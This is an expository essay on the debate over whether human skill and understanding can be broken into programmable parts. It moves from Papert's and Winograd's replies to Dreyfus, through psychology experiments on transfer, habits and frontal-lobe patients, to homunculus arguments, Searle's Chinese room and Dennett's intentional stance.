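Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's artificial intelligence group, drafted an angry reply. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he complained that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and defended Simon against the charge that he had hidden his programs' difficulties. Papert also made several objections that do not depend on the dispute about Simon.

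Papert first argued that introspection cannot settle what machines can do. How chess feels to a player does not show how a machine has to play it, and reveals little even about the brain. Papert observed that when he looks at a clear blue sky, he sees no sign of the discrete mosaic of his retina. If he is right, fringe consciousness is a fact about people's experience that a theory of the mind may have to explain, but it does not limit what engineers can build.

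Papert also accused Dreyfus of inferring from the failure of one method that every method must fail. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if the only way to find an item in a long list were to go through it item by item. If a million names are in alphabetical order, a program that repeatedly halves the list can find any of them in about 20 steps. Papert's other objection was that Dreyfus ignored the capacity of computers, asking whether they could play chess when he should have asked how well a computer of a given capacity could play. The failures of the first small machines did not show what a machine with a million times their capacity would do.

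In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and he described with relish how a ten-year-old beginner beat the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had never said a computer could not play chess, only that none yet played it well. That was a fair defence of his remark on amateur chess, but he had also suggested that programs were near their limit. In 1972 he wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have stopped improving, as one would expect from a digital computer.

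In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, so Papert was right that capacity mattered. Deep Blue is weaker evidence about zeroing in, because it won largely by counting out on a scale no person could approach.

Papert's objections show that Dreyfus had not proved that anything was impossible, but they give no positive reason to think that everyday skills divide into programmable parts. Around 1970, Papert and his colleague Marvin Minsky proposed a way to find such parts.

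### Micro-worlds

A micro-world is a small artificial domain that contains only the objects, properties and actions its designer has listed. Minsky and Papert admitted that almost everything true in one would be false in the real world, but they expected to learn from these simplified models, as physicists do from frictionless planes. The most impressive micro-world program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It simulated a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and an arm that could move them.

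Users typed instructions to SHRDLU in English. When told to pick up a red block with a green pyramid on it, the program moved the pyramid first. When told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it could not identify which one the user meant. It could explain why it had moved a block by tracing back through its goals. For example, it had moved the block to clear the top of another, which it needed for a stack the user had requested. Users could also define a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then have SHRDLU build one.

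SHRDLU could use context to resolve an ambiguity. In "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the pyramid may already be on a block, or the block may already be in the box. SHRDLU could check the table to see which was true. Dreyfus had said that people can resolve ambiguities of this kind and programs cannot, but here the whole context was a short list of objects and their positions.

Minsky and Papert hoped to cover everyday understanding with many small theories. They imagined a girl who tells a boy that his ball isn't very good and offers him a lollipop for it. To understand her, a machine would need theories of time, things, ownership, and people's motives for saying what they say. They conjectured that each theory would be fairly compact once researchers had found the right basic elements.

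In the 1979 second edition of his book, Dreyfus answered that the blocks world is not a small piece of our world. He argued that what people call the business world or the theatre world is an area of one shared everyday world, and that a person understands it because she already understands a great deal about the rest. He therefore doubted that anyone could reach everyday understanding by joining self-contained domains. In the lollipop example, whether the offer is a fair trade, a trick or a kindness depends on what the children think of the ball, what happened between them yesterday and how old they are, and a separate theory of trading would have to account for all of this.

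Simon conceded part of the point in 1977. SHRDLU could identify the blocks it owned, but its only test of ownership was whether a block carried the label "owned". Simon thought a program would understand ownership if it had better tests, such as remembering how it had acquired a thing or looking for a receipt. Each test would help, but a thief may have a receipt, and someone who received a thing as a present usually doesn't. As with the man hammering a nail, the dispute was over whether the list of tests ever ends.

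Winograd came to share some of these doubts. In 1976 he criticised programs of SHRDLU's generation for treating words as bricks from which meaning could be assembled, which made the programs brittle outside tightly specified subjects. By 1986 he and Fernando Flores were using the work of Martin Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main philosophical sources, to argue against the whole approach. His change of mind is significant because he knew the method's successes first-hand, but it is evidence about only one method. Minsky and Papert never assembled the full set of small theories that would have tested their conjecture.

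### Five stages of skill

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus set out their own account of skill in a 1980 report for the US Air Force and revised it in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Their account describes how adults learn from instruction, and driving is one of its main examples.

1. A novice follows rules about features that she can recognise without any experience, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. The brothers call these features context-free. Ten miles an hour is the same reading on a steep hill as on a flat road, so the rule will sometimes make her stall.
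2. An advanced beginner also uses cues that nobody has defined for her, such as the sound of an engine that needs a higher gear.
3. A competent driver notices more than she can handle, so she adopts a plan, such as getting there quickly, and attends to what bears on it. Having chosen the plan, she feels responsible for how it turns out.
4. A proficient driver who approaches a bend in the rain sees straight away that she is going too fast, but she still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator.
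5. An expert does not have to decide. Her foot comes off the accelerator when the speed feels wrong.

According to this account, explicit rules help people learn a skill, but experts no longer use them. The brothers applied this to expert systems, which were then attracting heavy investment. To build one, a programmer asks a specialist for the rules she follows. If the brothers are right, the specialist can answer only by going back to the rules she learned as a student, and the program will be competent at best.

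Experts may instead still follow rules without noticing, because practice has made the rules fast and automatic. The Dreyfus brothers reported that Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, held his own against a slightly weaker master while playing at five seconds a move and adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. This suggests that he did not need deliberate calculation to find good moves, but he could still have relied on rules or separate mechanisms that worked without his attention. Psychologists have better ways to test for these than asking experts how their skill feels.

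### Rules and mechanisms

Dreyfus often conflated the thesis that explicit rules cannot capture human skills with the thesis that no mechanism built from parts can have them. In 1965 he described fringe consciousness and tolerance of ambiguity as "uniquely human" and concluded that digital computers could not perform everyday activities. This sounds like the second thesis, or at least a version of it restricted to computers, but his arguments were mostly about programs for which programmers had written down the relevant features and rules.

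Dreyfus rejected the second thesis when he addressed it directly. He had no doubt that an artificial nervous system would be intelligent if it was sufficiently like ours and had sense organs and a body, and in a 2007 paper he was still asking for machines that resembled us in this way. In 1965 he even accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain's physics and chemistry, although he thought nobody could do it in practice. Such a simulation would follow explicit rules about ions and voltages, not about boxes or pens. The first thesis is therefore best understood as a claim about rules for the task, stated in terms of the things the task involves.

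Frank Rosenblatt had already tried to build a machine without rules of that kind. In the late 1950s he trained a network of simple units, the perceptron, to sort patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Rosenblatt thought it easier to specify a physical system and study what it learned than to specify the behaviour first and design a system to produce it. Minsky and Papert also attacked this approach in a 1969 book, partly because they wanted to rid the field of what they called a "holistic" misconception. They proved that a single-layer perceptron would need an impractically large number of parts to do some simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even. But their proofs did not cover networks with more layers. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that the intermediate units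 of such a network can, but need not, correspond to features a person would recognise.

Later learning systems bear mainly on the second thesis, and they count heavily against it as a claim about what machines can do. Language models, which run on digital computers, now usually interpret sentences like Bar-Hillel's correctly. In chess, DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. It still examined far more positions than a person does, but it had learned to choose which ones to examine.

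These systems do much less to settle the first thesis. Their engineers succeeded without writing rules for "pen" or for danger in chess, as Dreyfus would have expected, but someone might still extract such rules from a trained network. The systems also do not establish the decomposition claim just by having parts. AlphaZero's engineers specified a network, a search procedure and a training method, but they never built or tested a component for judging whether a piece is in danger. Training may have produced one anyway, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

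## Experiments on whether human action divides into components, 1901–2025

If skills have separate parts, practising one task should help with another only as far as the two tasks share parts. Many nineteenth-century educators expected a much broader benefit. They taught Latin and geometry partly because they thought these subjects strengthened the mind for everything else, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Psychologists began to test that belief around 1900.

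### Practice at one task and skill at another

Thorndike and Woodworth's *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901) describes how six people judged by eye the areas of paper rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular shapes. They then practised on rectangles alone, checking the true area after each guess, and retook the original test. If practice had strengthened a general ability to judge area, they should have improved about as much on circles as on rectangles.

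On the other shapes, the six subjects' average errors after training were 70, 19, 83, 175, 118 and 75 per cent of their errors before it, so two of them got worse. Every subject did relatively better on the rectangles except the one whose error fell to 19 per cent. According to Thorndike and Woodworth, this person had noticed a constant tendency to err in one direction and had learned to allow for it. The habit works for any shape, so they called it an "identical element" of both tasks. They concluded that practice at one task probably improves performance on another only where the two have such elements in common.

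In the third paper of the series, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people search printed pages for particular kinds of word. One subject practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes. The time needed to mark the verbs on a test fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and errors fell from 22 to 11. The same subject became only slightly faster at marking other parts of speech, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth called these experiments rough. There were few subjects, and the pages used before and after training were not equally difficult. Eight people who took some of the tests twice without training also became 5 to 14 per cent faster, so part of any gain in speed came from repeating the test.

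Thorndike and Woodworth thought that the parts of the mind were very small. They described it as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", and found that a person could be much better at judging one area than at judging another one square centimetre larger. If judging 41 square centimetres and judging 42 are separate skills, this would support the decomposition claim, but an engineer would have to build an enormous number of skills, and a machine might have none that fitted a new situation.

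The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review of research on training, points out that the theory of identical elements also has a circularity problem. Whenever practice on one task improves performance on another, one can infer that the two tasks shared an element. Testing the theory requires listing the elements before seeing the results.

In *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989), Mark Singley and John Anderson treated the elements of skill as production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. An example is "if the task is to delete this line, press control-k". They wrote 107 rules for text editing, enough to simulate the use of three programs, ED, EDT and Emacs. ED and EDT are line editors, which show and change one line at a time, while Emacs displays a page of text. Some rules worked for all three programs, and others for only one or two.

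Singley and Anderson (1985) had reported the experiment earlier in *The transfer of text-editing skill*, finding that practice with line editors helped people learn a screen editor. According to Taatgen's *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, the participants were secretarial school students who could type but had never used a text editor. They worked three hours a day on six days. Some used Emacs, the screen editor, throughout, while others spent four days on one or both line editors before changing to Emacs.

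People who began with ED took 115 seconds per correction on their first day and 44 seconds on their third. People who had spent two days on EDT took 46 seconds on their first day with ED. Practice on EDT had therefore saved them 69 seconds, against the 71 saved by practising on ED itself:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{115-46}{115-44}=\frac{69}{71}\approx 97\%$$

Singley and Anderson predicted how much skill would transfer between two text editors from the proportion of rules the editors shared, weighting each rule by how often people used it. They tested this prediction on the time people spent planning corrections, excluding typing time.

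| Stage of the correction | Change of editor | Observed transfer | Predicted from shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line | Line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
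| Changing the line | Line editor to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

Counting shared rules put the six cases in almost the right order, which is impressive for such a simple method. But every prediction was too low, and those for Emacs were far too low. Taatgen argued that production rules are too large to be the elements. In his model, each element only moves or compares a single piece of information. Someone counting from 2 to 5 retrieves the next number, checks whether it is the last, and repeats. Someone deciding whether a canary is an animal can go from canary to bird to animal in the same way, so practice at counting builds a routine that also helps with this question. The model fits the editing results better, but Taatgen built it decades after they were known, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

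Text editing is also a favourable case for the decomposition claim, because a manual can list every command and, in this experiment, marked pages showed the students which corrections to make. In everyday life people often have to work out what needs doing. Davida Charney and Lynne Reder, cited in the National Academies chapter, argue that recognising when to use a procedure is part of a skill, and that people don't practise it if their training always makes the right procedure obvious. The students had at most six days of practice, so the results are about beginners, whom the Dreyfus brothers also described as following rules. Transfer is good evidence that two tasks share something, but it does not show that they share a rule, since a network that reused some of its connections for both tasks could produce the same savings.

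### Actions that depend on the value of their outcome

Psychologists can also test whether a goal helps produce an action. They usually use outcome devaluation, a method that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed with rats at Cambridge in the early 1980s.

1. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and the experimenter then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few repetitions it refuses the pellets. Rats in a control group also become ill, but not after eating pellets, so they still like them.
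3. The experimenter returns the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

The lever has to deliver nothing during the test, or the rat could learn then that pressing brings something nasty. If it presses less than the control rats from the start, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad. Psychologists call such an action goal-directed. If the rat presses as much as before for food it would refuse to eat, they call the pressing a habit.

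In an experiment that Adams published in 1982, rats made either 100 or 500 rewarded presses before the devaluation. Rats that had turned against the pellets then pressed less than their controls if they had made 100 presses, but about as much if they had made 500. The movement was the same in both groups, but it still depended on the pellets' value only in the 100-press group.

In 2003, Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau damaged one of two neighbouring areas of the prefrontal cortex in rats that pressed a lever for food. Rats with damage to the first area kept pressing for devalued food even after little training. Rats with damage to the second area still responded to the change in value after long training. Both groups could press the lever, but each injury removed one way of producing the movement and spared the other. This is strong evidence that the two ways depend on separate mechanisms.

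The evidence from people is weaker. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a button for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day pressed less. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and her colleagues described five experiments in which extra training failed to produce habits. Forming a habit may take more than a few days in a laboratory.

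Outcome devaluation improves on the 1943 definition of purpose, since an observer who only watched the rats press the lever could not tell goal-directed action from habit. But it does not divide goal-directed action into further parts. It also does not solve Scheffler's problem of saying which goal an animal has, because a rat that turns against pellets also turns against their taste and smell.

### Patients who pass the tests and fail the errands

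Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three people whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests meant to detect frontal damage. But all three had severe difficulty with two tests that required them to organise several fairly simple tasks over 15 to 30 minutes.

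In one test, on a London shopping street, the patients had to buy things such as a brown loaf, collect the information they needed to send a postcard, and follow rules such as spending as little as possible. In the other, they had 15 minutes to divide among six tasks, which involved dictating a route, doing arithmetic and writing down the names of pictured objects. They typically spent too much time on one task and too little on the others.

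Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not reactivate it later unless something in front of them signalled it. Standard tests can easily miss this problem because, as *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* explains, they rarely require anyone to plan for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks.

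Three patients are too few to show how common the problem is, but other patients have it too. Alderman, Burgess and colleagues (2003), in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, gave an easier version of the test to a wider range of neurological patients. It still distinguished them from healthy people after allowing for differences in general cognitive ability.

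These patients seem to be a clear case of parts that work individually but fail in combination. A defender of the decomposition claim can answer that one part was missing, the one that reactivates an intention at the right time. That part may even be simple. In 2002 Tom Manly and his colleagues gave brain-injured patients a similar set of hotel tasks and played tones at irregular intervals to remind them to think about what they were doing. The patients divided their time much better with the tones, although the tones gave no information about which task to do next. An alarm can therefore partly replace the missing part. But it helped only because the patients could still judge what they ought to be doing when it sounded, and nobody had shown that this judgement was a separate part.

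Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, studied what they called goal neglect, in which a person understands and remembers a task requirement but disregards it. In their main task, pairs of letters and digits appeared side by side on a screen, and people had to read out the letters on one side. Towards the end of each series, a plus sign meant they should read from the right and a minus sign meant they should read from the left. Some people ignored the sign and carried on as before, although they could state the rule when asked. This was common after frontal damage and among healthy people with low scores on intelligence tests.

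Someone who neglects the sign can see it, knows what it means, and can read letters on either side. Each component seems to be present, but the person does not act on the sign. (Researchers have since measured a similar gap between what language models can do and what they do in pursuit of a goal.) In later experiments, Duncan and his colleagues gave two groups the same task but described a more complex set of rules to one of them. That group was much more likely to neglect a rule, even though its members could recall the rules afterwards.

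If each rule worked as a self-contained routine, hearing about additional rules should not have stopped it from working. The rules might still be separate routines that compete for a limited resource, as programs compete for a computer's memory. The experiments are therefore evidence against components that operate independently, but an engineer could still specify routines that compete one at a time, as long as she also tested them together.

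In a later review, Duncan linked fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, to dividing complex requirements into focused parts. If this is right, people may create some of the parts only when they face the task, and some people would do this better than others. Behaviour would then have components, but an engineer who built a fixed set of them would have left out the ability to create new ones.

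### Two models of making coffee

In the most direct dispute over whether everyday action has parts, both sides built computer models of someone making a cup of instant coffee. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice's model, published in 2000, relies on schemas, which are representations of familiar actions. Simple schemas belong to higher-level ones that break a goal into subgoals (Niki, Kumada and colleagues, 2019, *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks*).

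Each schema in Cooper and Shallice's model has a level of activation. The coffee-making schema activates the schemas for adding coffee, sugar and milk, and each of these activates simpler ones such as picking up and pouring. Objects in view also affect activation, so a visible sugar bowl makes adding sugar more likely. Conflicting schemas suppress each other, and the model carries out whichever one passes a threshold. When Cooper and Shallice disturbed the activation, the model made mistakes like those of some brain-injured patients, such as leaving out steps or using the wrong object.

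In 2004 Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut published a model with no schemas. It was a recurrent network, whose internal units receive their own previous state as well as new input. The input described the object the network was looking at and the one it was holding, and the output was the next action. They trained it on complete sequences for making coffee and tea, both of which included adding sugar. No unit or group of units was reserved for adding sugar. The pattern of activity during that step differed slightly between coffee and tea, which allowed the network to continue with the right drink afterwards.

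Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to the network's internal units. A little noise caused slips, mostly between subtasks, and the network often performed a whole subtask correctly but at the wrong time. Taatgen notes that actions from making tea could intrude while the network was making coffee. With more noise, the behaviour became fragmented, as it does in some patients.

The network omitted and repeated whole steps without having a separate mechanism for any of them, so when a person makes such a slip, it need not be evidence that the step has its own mechanism. The training sequences did consist of subtasks, though, so the division was present in the material the network learned from. Its success shows that divisions in a task can affect behaviour without dividing the mechanism, but not that human brains work this way.

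Noise disrupted the network more in the middle of a subtask than near the end, because in the middle the network kept only a faint record of the larger task. In 2005 Botvinick and Lauren Bylsma tested whether people show the same pattern by having them make coffee repeatedly and interrupting them at different points. People made more mistakes after interruptions in the middle of a subtask. The result supports the network model, but a schema theory could probably explain it too, if the schema for the whole task fades while a smaller one is active.

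Cooper and Shallice replied in 2006 that behaviour is too flexible to explain without goals. Because a person's goal is sweet coffee, she can look for a packet of sugar if the bowl is empty, or skip adding sugar if someone has already sweetened the coffee. Botvinick and Plaut's network had learned sequences, and Cooper and Shallice argued that it could not make such changes unless its training had covered them. Botvinick and Plaut answered that many of the criticisms applied to simplifications in their program and not to the underlying theory.

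Cooper and Shallice made the stronger case about flexibility, but Botvinick and Plaut had claimed only to explain routine behaviour. In 2014 Cooper, Nicolas Ruh and Denis Mareschal published a model that combined a recurrent network with explicit goals. People may have separable goals while the routines that serve them have no clear boundaries. That would partly support the decomposition claim, since an engineer could specify the goals separately but not the mechanisms that carry them out.

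### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if one uses words and the other shapes. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every test. Duncan and colleagues suggest that *g* largely reflects control functions of the frontal lobe. A critic of the decomposition claim might take the correlations as evidence that the mind has one general ability rather than many separate ones.

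Three years before Spearman's paper, Thorndike and Woodworth had used correlations to argue the opposite. They cited unpublished work by Clark Wissler, who had found almost no correlation between tests given to Columbia University students. They reasoned that if two abilities are uncorrelated, improving one does not improve the other, though a correlation would not prove that it does. Wissler's evidence was weak because the tests were unreliable and the students were a select group, both of which reduce correlations. When psychologists give better tests to a wider range of people, they almost always find positive correlations.

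Positive correlations do not show that there is a single ability either. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many independent elements could produce them. Suppose that each test score is the sum of some of these elements, which all vary equally from person to person. If test A uses $n_A$ elements, test B uses $n_B$, and they have $n_{AB}$ in common, the correlation between the scores is

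$$r=\frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A n_B}}$$

If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 500 of them at random, two tests will share about 250. Their scores will then have a correlation of about 250/500, or 0.5, even though the mind in this example has a thousand separate parts and no general ability. In 2006 Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed that the same pattern can also arise when abilities that are unrelated at first help each other develop, for example if reading enlarges a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

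Correlations also measure only how people differ. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but arms and legs are separate parts of the body. Conversely, two tests could both depend entirely on reading the instructions, but reading ability would add nothing to the correlation if everyone tested could read them equally well. To infer the parts of a mind from correlations, a psychologist needs assumptions about how the parts produce the scores, and the two sides dispute these assumptions.

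### Capabilities that can replace one another

Engineers who design machines to work alongside disabled people need to know which actions each person can perform. One approach lists elementary capabilities, such as reaching forward or gripping, and compares the score a task requires on each with the person's score. In *Conjugated Capabilities*, Mandischer, Füller and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing capabilities one at a time underestimates what people can do. Someone who cannot reach an object by stretching an arm may be able to get it by leaning forward.

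Suppose that fetching an object requires a score of 4 for reaching and 1 for bending, and that a worker scores 2 for reaching and 4 for bending. Comparing each score separately shows a shortfall of 2 in reaching, so the machine takes over. But if the worker leans forward, the task might require only 2 for reaching and 3 for bending, which the worker can manage. The task has no fixed list of requirements, because the amount of reaching it requires depends on how far the worker can bend.

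Mandischer and colleagues took their capabilities from a German scheme for assessing people's fitness for work. They recorded which capabilities depend on others, which are conditions for others, which occur together, and which can partly replace one another. In 476 assessments of Austrian patients who had completed rehabilitation, they found an average correlation of 0.52 between capabilities. They acknowledge that the correlations may arise partly because one illness can affect several capabilities at once, and partly because of therapists' scoring habits. The correlations therefore do not show that one capability can replace another, and the example of leaning forward is better evidence for this.

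An engineer could still build an arm and a back separately, but she could not say how far the arm has to reach without knowing what the back can do, and a machine that combined them would need a way to divide the work between them. This worker can do the job despite failing one of the separate tests, whereas the shopping patients passed tests of their separate abilities and failed at the larger task. Mandischer and colleagues left mental capabilities out of their network, partly because these influence so many of the others.

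## Dividing a mind into simpler agents, and Searle's objection, 1968–2026

A machine that combined a separately built arm and back would need something to divide the work between them. An engineer could add a controller, and a psychologist might suppose that people have one too. But if the controller has to understand the task as well as the whole person does, the psychologist has explained one intelligent agent by putting another inside it. Philosophers call the inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Its intelligence also needs explaining, and if each homunculus is explained by another, the series never ends, a problem known as the homunculus regress. The usual way to avoid this regress is to make each inner agent simpler than the one that contains it, until a piece of machinery can replace the simplest.

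### Little men with smaller jobs

In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor told a comic story about a homunculus, reproduced in The Mind is Metaphor's *There is a little man who lives in one's head*. When someone intends to tie her shoes, the little man takes down a book on tying shoes and reads the first instruction, to take one end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button with that label, and wheels and levers move her hand. He continues until he reaches the word "end", then puts the book back.

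Grasping a lace is complicated too, so Fodor imagined the little man ringing a foreman in charge of grasping. The foreman has workers of his own, whose jobs include searching the input for traces of shoelace and flexing the fingers (Pasanek, *The shop foreman*, an extract from the same paper). Fodor did not think any of these people existed, and he calls the little man a representative "pro tem" (for the time being) of faculties that no correct theory had yet specified (extract in Pasanek, 2011). Stich and Nichols suggest that Fodor's may be the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that the agent cannot consciously access.

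In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) described the general method, in which scientists often explain what a system can do by dividing that capacity into other capacities and saying how these are organised. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one job and the jobs are done in a certain order. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake from a recipe if no single instruction requires special skill. Other capacities need no such analysis. A cork rises in water because it is less dense, and a physicist can explain this from general laws without dividing rising into smaller abilities.

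An analysis can easily explain very little. Cummins points out that each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and that these sounds combine into a noise characteristic of mammals. This is presumably true but not very informative, because the parts do the same kind of thing as the whole. An analysis explains more when the smaller capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind. Their organisation then has to be more complex to make up the difference.

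Daniel Dennett used the same idea against the regress in the 1970s. He thought a homunculus was harmless as long as it did not have all the talents it was supposed to explain. Explaining intelligent behaviour as the work of a committee of ignorant, narrow-minded agents is progress, he argued, and each agent may in turn be a committee of even more ignorant ones. The agents at the bottom only have to remember whether to say yes or no, which a machine can do.

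### Finding the mint tea

Fetching a particular tea is simple enough to break down into its most basic steps. Suppose a guest has asked for mint, and every tin is labelled with the name of its tea in a code that uses five binary digits for each letter, from 00001 for A to 11010 for Z.

1. The first agent has to fetch the right tin. It can employ one agent to move along the shelf and another to say whether the name on a tin matches the name the guest gave.
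2. The agent that compares names does not have to know what they mean. It can employ one agent for each position in the name, and stop the search when all of them say yes.
3. An agent that compares two letters does not have to know the alphabet. It can employ five agents, each of which compares two digits.
4. An agent that compares two digits has to say yes if both are 0 or both are 1. A pair of switches can replace it, wired like those at the top and bottom of a staircase so that a lamp lights when their positions match.

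For a four-letter name this takes 20 pairs of switches, and a circuit stops the search only if the switches in all 20 pairs match. If the first tin contains maté, the search moves on, because the second letters of MINT and MATE have different codes, 01001 and 00001.

This is a good explanation by Cummins's standards, since matching two digits is much simpler than fetching tea and a different kind of task. But in the example, somebody has already put the names into code. An agent that had to read handwritten labels would be much harder to divide into simpler agents. Engineers now usually train a network to read handwriting. The network's arithmetic can still be broken down into operations on binary digits, but its intermediate steps need not be jobs that anyone would think of giving to an assistant.

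Another agent would have to decide what to bring if there were no mint. It would need to know that camomile will probably do, that mint sauce will not, and that a guest with a cold might prefer lemon. It would therefore need to know almost as much about guests and drinks as the host does. Dennett's argument requires every agent to be simpler than the one above it, but nobody has shown how to make this agent simpler by writing down a list of smaller jobs.

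### The Chinese room

Even a complete analysis might leave the system without any thoughts about mint. Searle's argument of 1980 concerns a capacity that somebody has already reduced to a program. He imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols he receives, and he can identify them all by shape. People outside find his answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument has two premises:

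1. If running a certain program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program by following its rules, and he would still not understand Chinese.

So running a program is not enough to understand Chinese. Searle draws the same conclusion about every other intentional state, because the argument does not depend on the language.

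According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program, and the whole system, including the rules and the stores of symbols, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. He would know that the English word "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, but all he would know about the Chinese symbols is which squiggle follows which.

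Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are causally connected to real objects such as hamburgers. Searle answered that this concedes his main point, because it requires something besides the program. He also imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he cannot tell which, and he learns no Chinese.

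The first of these answers works against someone who thinks a program is enough by itself, but a defender of the relevance claim never thought so. She holds that a symbol has to matter to a task in the world, and the camera and limbs may give it such a task. Only Searle's second answer applies to her view, and it again assumes that if the man inside doesn't understand, nothing does.

### Parts and wholes

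It is a fallacy to argue that a whole does not understand because none of its parts does. A house can keep out the rain even though no single brick can. Searle can't rely on this inference, because he thinks that brains produce understanding and presumably doesn't think that single nerve cells understand anything. In the original Chinese room he is only a part of the system, so his failure to understand Chinese does not show that the system fails to understand it.

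Memorising the rules avoids this fallacy, but the philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that it invites the opposite one. Searle now infers that no part of him understands Chinese because he doesn't, which is like inferring that a bicycle has no round parts because it isn't round. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain sincerely deny seeing a light but can still point to it much better than chance, so part of a person can use information that the person cannot report. If someone asked Searle in Chinese whether he understood, the answer would be yes, and if someone asked in English, it would be no. Searle trusts the English answer, which is good evidence about him, but the two sides dispute whether it is evidence about everything in his head.

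The scale of the task also makes the example hard to judge. A language model with 70 billion parameters typically does around 140 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. At one operation a second, Searle would need over 4,000 years for each one. He could fairly reply that slowness would not create understanding, but most people who consult their intuition about the room picture a man with a few slips of paper.

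In 1990, Searle published a more general version of the argument that needs no inference between parts and wholes. Its first premise is that programs consist of formal rules for handling symbols. The second is that minds have contents, meaning that their states are about things. The third is that formal rules are not enough for contents. Searle concludes that programs are not enough for minds. The argument depends most on the third premise, which he supports mainly with the Chinese room.

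In 1996, David Chalmers replied with a parody of Searle's argument. Recipes are formal instructions, formal instructions are not enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to produce a cake. The mistake is confusing the recipe with the baking, and Chalmers thinks Searle similarly confuses a program with the physical process of running it. Searle can reply that a cake is crumbly because of its flour and butter, which the recipe specifies, whereas a program can run on anything with enough stable states. The parody shows that a running program may have properties that a written one lacks, but not that aboutness is one of them.

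Searle also attacked Dennett's hierarchy directly. Dennett's simplest agents handle zeros and ones, but Searle argued that a circuit contains only voltages, which count as digits because somebody uses them that way. In the tea example, a lit lamp means "these match" only by convention, and an engineer could let it mean "these differ" and build the rest of the machine to suit. For Searle, the last homunculus is therefore the user, who is outside the machine. Nizami makes a related complaint about neuroscience in *Reductionism ad absurdum*. He thinks the researchers act as proxies for homunculi that read the brain's signals.

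Someone chose what the lamp means, but once the machine exists, its switches make it stop at one tin and pass another, whatever anyone calls their positions. The hierarchy can explain this behaviour without referring to a user. It might have to refer to one to explain why the machine's states are about mint, since the machine would stop at the same label if the tin contained rat poison.

### Dennett's intentional stance

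Dennett denied that aboutness requires anything beyond the organisation that makes a system behave as it does. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. The physical stance bases predictions on the system's material and the laws of physics. The design stance bases them on what the system is for, as when someone expects a toaster to make toast. The intentional stance involves working out what a rational agent in the system's situation ought to believe and want, then predicting that the system will do what serves those wants. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously* (Bridewell, 2022) gives the example of Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, who played DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee could not predict the program's moves from its code, so he had to consider what a rational opponent would do to win.

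Dennett held that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in many circumstances. Researchers have since built numerical measures of goal-directedness on this idea. One objection to Dennett's view is that someone has to adopt the stance, and that person's beliefs can't all depend on further interpreters. Dennett answered that the patterns in behaviour are real whether or not anyone notices them.

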